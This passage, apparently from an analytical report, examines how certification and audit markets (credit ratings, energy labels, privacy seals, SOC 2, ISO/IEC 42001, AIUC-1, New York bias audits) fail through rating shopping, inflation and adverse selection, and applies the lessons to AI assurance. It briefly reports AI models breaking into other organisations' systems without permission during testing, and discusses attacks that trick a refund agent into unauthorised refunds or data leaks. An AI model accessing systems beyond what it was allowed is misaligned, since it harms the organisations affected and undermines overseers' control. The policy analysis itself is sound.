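An AI developer has similar choices. It can submit its simplest agent for certification, or sell customers with difficult uses an uncertified agent instead of the certified one. A more detailed score for the certified agent would not reveal either choice. Buyers would need a scope statement and some idea of what the developer had left out.

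### Which lessons carry over to AI

In every one of these markets, someone could measure quality after the firm had responded. Engineers can sample a factory's waste water again, and eBay can count complaints. Such measurements let researchers tell real improvement from false reports, and a regulator or platform could use them to reward real improvement. AI safety can partly be measured in this way.

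The three rows of Brightdesk's test differ in how easily failures can be detected. An unauthorised refund leaves a record in the shop's accounts, so a shop could count such refunds every month, much as eBay counts complaints. A false statement about the returns policy is discovered only if a customer checks it or complains. A customer whose address leaked may never find out. A credential based on records from real customers would therefore work best for refunds, where problems are easiest to see, and would give developers the most reason to improve there. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of checkable and uncheckable work, applied to outcomes instead of effort.

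A certification scheme could borrow Gujarat's back-checks by having a second team repeat a random fifth of the attacks. A disagreement between the teams would be weaker evidence that the first team had lied than it was in Gujarat, because Brightdesk might have changed the agent's instructions or given it a new tool in the ten days between tests. The scheme would therefore have to keep a copy of the exact version tested and its settings. Random assignment is also more expensive when an auditor needs weeks to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such cases a regulator could assign auditors for more than a year at a time.

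Chile's limits applied to the amount of sugar in food, which is close to what public health officials care about. The criteria for an AI credential can be much further from what buyers care about, as with Brightdesk's complaints procedure. Leslie doubted that the success he saw with restaurants would carry over to health insurance plans. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that customers want different things from a plan, and that insurers might chase the best grade even if its criteria were wrong for their customers. Customers of AI agents differ in what they want at least as much as patients do.

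Rare failures are the hardest to check for. Suppose an agent leaks a customer's data once in every 100,000 conversations. A back-check of 1,000 conversations would miss the problem 99% of the time, yet an agent that handles ten million conversations a year would leak data about 100 times. Counting accidents after they happen may not settle the matter either. Ho and colleagues had planned to judge a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle by hospital admissions for food poisoning, but admissions were so erratic that even a 20% reduction would have been hard to detect. Hospitals have recorded food poisoning for decades. A regulator trying to learn whether certified AI systems cause fewer serious accidents would have a much shorter record, and the systems would keep changing while it collected more data.

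## Rating inflation and who seeks certificates

A credential that is informative to buyers at launch may be much less so ten years later. Its standard can become less strict, and the firms with the most to hide may be the most eager to get it. Credit ratings and website privacy seals provide useful evidence on both problems, because researchers could compare them with how the bonds performed and how the websites behaved.

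### How honest ratings become flattering ones

Credit rating agencies grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Investors originally paid for these grades. According to Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, the agencies began charging the bonds' issuers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying. Most AI certifiers also use this issuer-pays arrangement, in which a firm chooses and pays its own assessor.

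An issuer-pays system can inflate published ratings even if every assessor is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models agencies whose estimates are each right on average. But an issuer can see each rating privately before deciding whether to publish it, so it can collect two ratings and publish only the better one. Economists call this ratings shopping.

Suppose a refund agent is worth $60,000 a year to a shop, and two certifiers estimate its value with independent errors that follow a bell curve. If the errors have a standard deviation of $2,000, the higher estimate is about $1,100 too high on average. If the standard deviation is $20,000, the higher estimate is about $11,300 too high, and with a third certifier the highest is about $16,900 too high. Trying several certifiers also makes a badge easier to get. If an unsafe agent has a 28% chance of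 passing one certifier's test, and its developer can try three certifiers without disclosing failures, its chance of getting a badge rises to 63%.

Issuers had been paying for their own ratings for over thirty years before inflated ratings became a major concern. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that this happened because the products being rated changed. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so its issuer gains little from hiding a rating and may publish them all to reassure investors. Agencies disagree more about complex products, and once a product is complex enough, its issuer gains by collecting several ratings and publishing only the best. Investors who don't notice the change in products will keep trusting ratings because they were reliable in the past. AI agents are hard to assess, so certifiers may often disagree about them too.

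Some certifiers also inflate their ratings. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model an agency that is paid only if the issuer likes the rating enough to publish it. The agency's reputation suffers if a product it rated highly then defaults. Some investors allow for the agency's incentives, but others take ratings at face value.

Suppose a certifier finds an agent careless but would earn $20,000 by passing it. If the agent later causes a public scandal, the certifier will lose $100,000 of future business. When the chance of a scandal is 30%, the expected loss is $30,000, so the certifier refuses. At 10%, the expected loss falls to $10,000, and the certifier issues the badge. Trusting customers make the problem worse because they pay more for badged products, which makes developers willing to pay more for badges. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect the most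 rating inflation in booms, when more buyers are trusting and fewer bad products are exposed.

They also expect agencies to favour issuers that bring repeat business. Twelve firms arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in a sample that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined. A certifier with a few large AI developers as customers would face similar pressure to favour them.

### What happened to credit ratings

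Some of the clearest evidence of inflation comes from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on the income in layers called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even when the underlying loans are risky. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used data on 916 CDOs from one of the major agencies to compare the share of each CDO that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share that actually received the rating.

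Griffin and Tang reported in a 2009 draft that the agency adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases. On average, the adjustments added 12.1% of the CDO to its AAA tranche. They were largest for the deals with the smallest AAA share under the model. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed an average of 42.6% of the deal to be AAA, and adjustments added another 26.8%. In the top fifth, where the model allowed about 85%, the average adjustment was close to zero.

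The agency also applied a looser standard than the one it published. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down. After allowing for both problems, Griffin and Tang conclude that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for BBB, the lowest investment grade. In the draft, they estimate that correct ratings would have reduced the value of the 916 deals by $86 billion.

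Adjustments can be legitimate, since an analyst may know something that a model leaves out. But the managers' experience and the deals' insurance did not explain these adjustments, and the CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. This is strong evidence that the adjustments made the ratings less accurate, though it doesn't show why the analysts made them.

There are also signs that issuers shopped for favorable ratings. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. One explanation is that other agencies would have rated them lower. Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they could often predict a rating without requesting one and adjust a deal until it just qualified. An AI developer with a copy of a certifier's test could similarly adjust a system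 until it just passed.

The evidence on ordinary corporate bonds is more disputed. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated that market, but a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of the ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch gained more ground, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting bond yields and defaults. In one analysis, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

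Ratings shopping probably didn't cause the inflation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, which gave agencies less reason to protect theirs. Reputation is a slow check in any case, because a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating.

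Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question, adjusting for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Evidence from other markets is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016 were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings improved when S&P began competing with the only existing agency. The CDO evidence is therefore a stronger reason to worry about rating inflation than the evidence that competition causes it.

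### Why competition can work in theory

In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know, while Bolton and colleagues find in *The Credit Ratings Game* that two agencies often serve the market worse than one. Much of the difference arises because Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a disclosure rule in advance, so buyers can trust a rival that offers exact grades. The agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model can't commit to honesty, and only the fear of a damaged reputation restrains them from inflating ratings. A second agency also gives issuers another chance at a good rating.

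Certifiers that keep their promises may still compete by setting different pass marks. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) presents a model in which one certifier sets a high mark and the other sets the lowest mark possible. This suits both, because similar marks would lead to a price war. The better sellers choose the strict certifier and the rest choose the lenient one, so buyers learn something from the certifier's name that a shop would miss if it saw only the word "certified". The paper finds a similar ordering in ratings of European banks. S&P was 4.6% less likely than Moody's to award an investment-grade rating, and Moody's was 2.3% less likely than Fitch.

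Reforms can reduce the conflict of interest without limiting competition. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main agencies under which issuers pay upfront, whatever the rating. Bolton and colleagues find that this removes the agency's reason to inflate, but an issuer can still pay for several ratings and publish only the best. They would therefore also require publication of every rating an issuer requests. Since an agency paid upfront may do careless work, they suggest that regulators oversee its methods too. For AI, a public register that lists each test before it begins would stop a developer from reporting only the tests it passed.

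Charging buyers instead would stop sellers from shopping for favorable ratings, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for ratings could collapse if buyers wait for someone else to pay. Agencies could also rate products without an invitation. Wang and Xu (2015), in *Race to the Top*, find that competition between agencies increases rating inflation when issuers commission the ratings, but reduces it when agencies can also publish unsolicited ones. Unsolicited ratings would be easiest for public chatbots.

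### When everyone gets an A

A grade can also become less useful without anyone lowering the standard. The European Union's energy label for appliances originally ran from A to G. As products improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ at the top. Manufacturers' products filled the new grades too, leaving the classes below D "virtually empty", according to the European Commission (2021). Surveys suggested that a plain A to G scale would better guide shoppers to efficient products, because the difference between A++ and A+++ was less obvious to them.

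In March 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, with much stricter requirements for each letter. The European Commission (2020) explained that an A+++ fridge could become a C, and an A++ dishwasher an E, without using any more electricity. It planned to leave class A empty at first to give manufacturers something to aim for.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) now provides for this to happen again. The text on vLex defines the label as a closed scale from A to G, so regulators cannot add more plus signs. According to Parltrack's summary, rescaling follows if the Commission estimates that 30% of the units sold in a product group are in class A, or 50% are in A and B. The aim is to rescale about once every ten years to avoid overburdening suppliers and shops. During negotiations, the Commission wanted to leave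 the top two classes empty after a rescaling, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to leave only one empty, according to the European Parliament's *Review of the Energy Efficiency Labelling Directive 2010/30/EU*.

Unlike the CDO ratings, the A+++ label on fridges was accurate, but it no longer helped shoppers choose between fridges. The same happens to any fixed pass mark as technology improves. When the pass rate rises from 90% to 98%, the average information in a result falls from 0.47 bits to 0.14.

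A crowded top grade could be good news for safety, because shops don't need help choosing between refund agents if they all clear a high enough mark. But unlike fridges, refund agents face attackers who can improve their methods. Brightdesk's agent passed its retest because it gave in to only 0.5% of refund attacks, below the 1% limit. If attackers find methods that work five times as often, it will give in to 2.5%, even though neither the agent nor the certifier's test has changed. A certifier that repeats the same attacks every quarter would keep renewing a badge that no longer indicates the same protection.

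AI certifiers would probably have to revise their tests much more often than once a decade, and a badge should show which version of the test it is based on. Private certifiers may hesitate to raise their standards, because doing so would take badges away from paying customers.

### When the worst firms want the badge most

In most of the earlier models, good sellers gain the most from certification because bad ones expect to fail. If nearly everyone passes, bad sellers can gain more than good ones. A famous shop gains little from a trust seal because customers already trust it, while a website that plans to abuse its visitors' data may gain a lot.

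Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year and is worth $5,000 to a famous shop, $15,000 to an honest but unknown one and $30,000 to a dishonest one. If anyone can get the seal by filling in a form, the famous shop declines and the other two buy it. Now suppose the certifier charges the $8,000 before it investigates, keeps the money whatever it finds, and catches four in five dishonest applicants. The dishonest shop now has a one in five chance of gaining $30,000, worth $6,000 on average. That is less than the fee, so it no longer applies, but the honest unknown shop still does.

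Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether this reversal happens in practice. He matched about half a million of the most popular websites with the membership lists of two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. He judged the sites' behaviour using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots visited websites, entered a different email address in each form and counted the junk mail that followed. The robots also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

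| Popular websites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy, by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Most sites with a TRUSTe seal passed the tests, but they failed more often than sites without one, so seeing a seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious. The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

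TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. Like most certifiers, it earned a fee only when it issued a certificate, and Edelman cites a report that it had revoked only two in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any required a member to change its practices. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own rules. Only three of its sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests, too few to show that its members were better than average, but there was no sign that it attracted worse-than-average sites.

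BBBOnLine's strict privacy standards limited how many sites it certified. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones. It also ran a reliability seal with about fifty thousand members, but it examined them less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

TRUSTe's quality seems to have fallen over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their recent behaviour, so the trend is only approximate. It fits his theory that dubious sites join later to exploit the reputation that respectable early members built. Because the public is slow to notice the change, a seal's reputation may protect buyers least when the seal is most familiar.

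TRUSTe disputed an earlier version of the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly marked sites as untrustworthy, and that some of the sites Edelman named were no longer members. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But about 27 of the 50 failing TRUSTe sites would have to be mistakes for its members' failure rate to match the 2.5% rate of other sites. TRUSTe's more serious point is that it and SiteAdvisor measured different things, since TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send. That may excuse TRUSTe, but it wouldn't help a visitor who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

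Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a developer typically hires an approved laboratory, and a national authority certifies the result. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that developers would look for a laboratory that asked fewer questions, charged less or finished sooner. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement like Edelman's. Random assignment, one of the reforms in the Gujarat trial, would prevent developers from choosing their laboratory.

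Edelman's proposals include making certifiers liable when they negligently approve a bad site, and publishing complaints about members. But liability has side effects. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed American credit rating agencies to more legal risk, yet Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found no evidence that the agencies' corporate bond ratings became more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. A certifier that can be sued only over the agents it passes might similarly protect itself by failing good ones.

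### Coarse grades and bribery

A certifier might also sell a false result, which economists call capture. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, show that a less precise certificate can make capture less tempting. In their model, buyers learn a product's true quality by using it, and never trust the certifier again if they catch it lying. The certifier therefore compares the largest bribe it could get now with the honest business it would lose later.

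Suppose refund agents are worth nothing, $50,000 or $100,000 a year, and the two better kinds are equally common. If the certifier gives exact grades, the developer of a worthless agent would pay up to $100,000 for the top one. If it gives both better kinds the same pass, a pass is worth $75,000, so the largest possible bribe falls to $75,000. A certifier whose future business is worth $80,000 would take the larger bribe but refuse the smaller one. One whose future business is worth $110,000 would refuse both, and one with $60,000 would take either. In this example, coarse grades therefore prevent bribery only when the certifier's future business is worth between $75,000 and $100,000.

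The main version of the model has two levels of quality, so the certifier adds noise instead of merging grades. It randomly selects some good products for the top certificate and gives the rest a lower certificate, which every bad product also receives. Because the lower certificate has some value, the developer of a bad product gains less by bribing the certifier for the top one. Pollrich and Wagner warn that forcing certifiers to be more precise could make capture harder to prevent.

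Their argument is weaker where buyers can't discover the truth. A shop might never learn of a leaked address, so a certifier could sell a false privacy result with little fear of losing business. A coarse scheme also doesn't remove the value of crossing the pass mark, which was enough to produce false readings in Gujarat. And the threat of losing future business deters a certifier only to the extent that it expects some, so a new certifier with few customers may have the least to lose by selling a pass.

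## What the AI assurance market shows so far

So far there is little evidence, of the kind Edelman gathered for websites, on how certified AI systems perform. The market does have a record of promises, published scopes, take-up and a few failures. The largest promise came in autumn 2026, when six American companies agreed to let outsiders examine their safety controls.

### The White House accord

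On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

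Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended break-ins to other systems, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then check the monitoring independently. A committee of independent directors will receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems. Recent incidents had raised the worry about break-ins. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

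The outside auditor's task is narrow. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause, which asks for an assessment of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose Brightdesk designs a monitor to catch half of all unauthorised refunds, and it catches 55%. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor operates as intended, although 45% of unauthorised refunds get through. A rival whose monitor was designed to catch 95% but caught 93% would get a worse report, even though its monitor is much better.

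The accord set no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some. By then, SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House statement.

| Deadline | Commitment | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when the work ends |
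| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the meeting takes place on time |

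A company can therefore meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. It must also hire the auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. The auditor could wait for the standards, or it could help to write them and then judge the company against standards it had helped to write. The December meeting and the hiring deadline are four weeks apart, about as long as the most basic of Brundage and colleagues' audits takes.

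If all six companies meet the deadline, they will all have auditors, so having one will not help anyone choose among them. The accord could still make their models safer, because directors who receive a critical report may act on it. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories say that the four layers will also give customers and the public confidence. But the auditor's reports go to a board committee, and the layers do not mention publication, so customers may learn only that an audit happened.

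### Who may be an auditor

The accord does not define a qualified auditor or specify what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, independent review of their work, and reports with clear scope and limits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules about qualifications would probably bring her firm business and keep some competitors out. But the gap she describes is easy to confirm, because the clause refers only to an "independent external auditor or evaluator".

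Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, who also has a stake in this market, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Suppose a thorough audit costs $40,000 and a cursory one costs $10,000, and both entitle a developer to say that an independent auditor assessed its controls. A developer that only wants to make that claim will buy the cursory audit. This is a lemons problem among auditors, and it is worse than Akerlof's in one respect, because a developer with something to hide may prefer a bad audit, while Akerlof's used-car buyers wanted good cars.

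Some evaluators had proposed rules before the accord appeared. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, came out on 18 September. It proposes that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, that they have no other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. It also calls for companies to use several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. Those disagreements could help a buyer judge how uncertain the conclusion is, but a joint verdict would merge them into a single result. Under the proposal, evaluators would also disclose what access they had, which would help readers tell an audit based on internal records from one based on a company's own statements.

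Anthropic has published more about its evaluators than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it has begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, access like that of an employee, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This is the company's own account. The work with Accenture would test the letter's rule about other business, because the two companies announced a commercial partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture trains its staff to use Claude and helps clients adopt it. The accord offers no way to decide whether that partnership is "significant".

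Anthropic also gives a reason, absent from the economic models, for withholding detail. Some evidence about a model's dangers would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. For example, a report on how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack could serve as instructions. Evaluators can read the sensitive evidence and publish their reasoning without it. The public must then trust the evaluators' judgement, so the conditions for independence matter more when outsiders can check less.

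Qualified and independent auditors would still need good tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Accountants have centuries of practice in checking a company's cash, while evaluators have very little in testing whether a model would behave differently if it knew nobody was watching.

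### Verification under state law

States have also taken up the idea of outside checks. Connecticut has a pilot of independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems under state oversight. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. In its original form, the bill would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage.

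State oversight could discourage certifiers from being lenient, because a state can withdraw its approval. But oversight would work better than reputation only if the state checked how systems behaved after certification, or repeated some of the tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

A legal defence would make developers much keener to be certified, but it could also make them less careful about risks the certifier does not check. Suppose such risks would cost a developer $300,000 a year in lawsuits, and $200,000 of extra safety work would prevent those lawsuits. Doing the work saves the developer $100,000. If a certificate blocks two thirds of the claims, the expected cost of lawsuits falls to $100,000 and the work no longer pays. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the certificate would reward the checkable work while removing one of the few rewards for the rest. The Center for Democracy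 and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people, and a broad legal defence could have that effect.

A narrower defence, covering only the risks the certifier had tested, would do less harm. Brightdesk could use its certificate in a dispute about a refund attack but not in one about a false statement of shop policy. Courts would need the scope statement, not just the word "certified", to determine which kind of claim the defence covered.

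### The small print of three credentials

Companies already display ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates, and each comes with a scope that the badge omits.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally states which part of a business it covers. When Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, it named four services: Amazon Bedrock (access to AI models), Amazon Q Business (a workplace assistant), a tool that extracts text from scanned documents, and a tool that transcribes speech. Amazon then sold many other AI services. A customer who heard only that Amazon Web Services was certified could easily have assumed that the certificate covered them all.

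The standard has an annex of 38 controls, such as assessing a system's effects on people and recording where its data came from. To earn the certificate, each company writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out any others. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate with different controls, and a buyer who wants to compare them usually has to ask for their statements.

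Neither document gives a limit on how often an AI system may fail, because the standard is about management. Brightdesk could record that its agent misstates shop policy in 15% of attempts to make it do so, assign someone to watch the figure, review it every quarter and decide to accept it. An auditor might object that the company had judged the risk badly, but could not point to a limit in the standard that the agent had exceeded.

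Almost every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which of the other four subjects, such as privacy, to add. That makes 16 possible combinations. Each can be a type 2 report or a type 1 report, which covers only the design of the controls on a single date. "SOC 2" on a website could therefore refer to any of 32 examinations.

The outcome of a SOC 2 examination can vary too. An auditor who finds that some controls fell short can issue a qualified opinion, which identifies those controls. The company still has a SOC 2 report and can truthfully say that it completed the examination.

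For AI products, how a SOC 2 report treats suppliers may matter most. The report can leave out a supplier's controls if it discloses the omission. Like many small developers, Brightdesk builds its agent on a language model rented from a larger company. Its report might describe in detail how Brightdesk protects passwords but exclude everything that happens inside the model. A shop could learn this from the report's description of the system, but not from the badge.

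AIUC-1 tests the product more directly because it requires attacks on the agent, repeated every quarter. Suppose Brightdesk changes its agent once a week. A quarter has 13 weeks, so on a typical day the latest test is six or seven weeks old and the agent has changed six or seven times since. A fault that appears at a random time will last an average of six and a half weeks before the next test can find it, compared with 26 weeks with yearly tests. Quarterly testing is a clear improvement, but it leaves the shop exposed to changes made between tests, such as Brightdesk's new store-credit tool.

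| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How a company manages its AI work | A service provider's controls | A developer's policies and controls, and one agent's responses to attacks |
| What the company chooses | The part of the business, and which controls apply | The subjects beyond security, the type of report and the period | The agent it submits |
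| Where a buyer finds the detail | The certificate's scope and the statement of applicability | The restricted report | The audit and test results |
| What a buyer may wrongly assume | That the product passed a safety test | That the auditor tested the AI model | That the test covered the agent's latest version |

The AICPA and AIUC now offer SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certification together. Desai, whose firm audits for both schemes, calls the combination a promising step. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 provides evidence about the company over several months, while AIUC-1 provides evidence about the agent on particular days. A buyer would still need to know which scheme covers a given risk. A customer's address leaking because an employee left a database open would fall under SOC 2, but if an attacker tricked the agent into revealing the address, only the AIUC-1 tests would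 have been likely to find the weakness.

Desai also says an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it is reviewing. That concern applies to the scheme she praises, because AIUC helps developers prepare for its tests. This help may make agents safer, as coaching helped Brazilian students learn. But it also gives AIUC a reason to find that its own advice worked, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat a sample of its tests.

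### Delve and LiteLLM

The most serious public accusation about such credentials concerns SOC 2, the most established of the three. In March 2026, an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security and privacy audits, of producing fake compliance. The group alleged that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports for Delve's customers were nearly identical. Delve denies fabricating evidence and says that it supplies software and templates, and that independent auditors issue the reports.

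Similarity alone does not prove fraud. Auditors' opinions follow standard wording, and small companies that use the same software may well have the same controls. But the descriptions of each company's system and the results of the auditor's tests ought to differ. Anyone with the files could count how many reports mention a control that failed. If only one company in a hundred had a lapse worth reporting, and the lapses were independent, the chance that all 493 reports would be clean is less than 1%. A long run of clean results would be stronger evidence than repeated phrases that the auditors did little real testing.

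LiteLLM, one of the companies certified through Delve, makes a widely used open-source tool that lets programmers send requests to many AI models. Later in March, attackers put malware that steals passwords and keys into releases of the tool. LiteLLM then said it would leave Delve and redo its certifications through a competitor, Vanta, with an independent auditor.

The malware is weak evidence that the earlier certificates were worthless. A SOC 2 report does not guarantee that a company will never suffer an attack, and companies with thorough audits suffer them too. Suppose a genuine audit halves the yearly chance of such an attack from 4% to 2%. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a company's audit was worthless should raise that estimate to about 18% after an attack. The recertification is also inconclusive. It shows that LiteLLM no longer thought the old credentials would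 reassure its customers, which a company might conclude whether or not the allegations were true.

If the allegations are true, somebody produced false reports, and many buyers accepted the badge without noticing. A more detailed format would not have prevented the false reports, because a person willing to invent a pass could also invent a forty-page report, which language models have made easy to write.

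Detail gives readers more chances to catch a forgery. Suppose one in ten of the specific claims in a fabricated report is visibly wrong, such as a claim that names a server the company doesn't use. A buyer who checks three claims at random has a 27% chance of finding an error. If ten buyers each check a different set of three claims, the chance that at least one finds an error is 96%. This protection disappears if buyers file the report unread or look only for the badge.

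The limited circulation of SOC 2 reports may also have made copying harder to detect. A buyer who receives one vendor's report under a confidentiality agreement cannot see that another vendor's report is nearly identical. The anonymous group could compare hundreds of reports only because someone had leaked them. A public register could help even without whole reports. If it listed the auditor, the period, the subjects covered and the number of failed controls for each report, anyone could spot an auditor that had examined hundreds of companies and never found a problem.

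The case also bears on Desai's argument that AI assurance should borrow from accounting, which has spent decades developing standards for competence and independence. Only licensed accountants can issue SOC 2 reports, and other accountants review their firms' work, usually every three years. If the allegations are true, those rules did not prevent hundreds of empty audits, and a leak exposed them before the profession did. In that case, defining "qualified auditor" in the accord would be a useful start, but someone would still have to repeat some of the auditors' work.

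### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to publish figures rather than a pass-or-fail credential. It applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias each year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool.

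The summary gives a selection rate for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group, and an "impact ratio" that divides each rate by the highest. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Many readers will therefore apply that threshold.

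*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and found 18, along with 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and it lets each employer decide whether its own tool does so. An employer without a posted audit may therefore be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may not use a tool at all.

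The 18 audits are therefore compatible with almost any rate of compliance. If 5% of the 391 employers used a tool the law covers, about 20 should have posted an audit, and nearly all complied. If half used one, about 195 should have posted an audit, and fewer than one in ten complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because finding no audit does not show that an employer broke the law.

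Employers that use no automated tool have no audit to post, so silence does not reveal which employers use biased tools, as the unravelling argument predicts it would. Suppose that 60 of 100 employers use no tool, 20 use a fair one and post their audits, and 20 use a biased one and post nothing. A job applicant who finds no audit can infer only a one in four chance that the employer uses a biased tool. If employers without a tool had to post a one-line statement saying so, only the 20 with biased tools would still be silent, unless they lied. Applicants would learn more from these statements than from any further detail in the audits.

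Nearly all the posted audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that discretion may also explain this, since an employer with a bad result can decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool. The high ratios could also mean that the tools were fair, or that employers fixed or dropped the biased ones before posting. The published figures look the same in each case, as with the pollution readings in Gujarat, so someone would have to test the unreported tools to find out which explanation is right.

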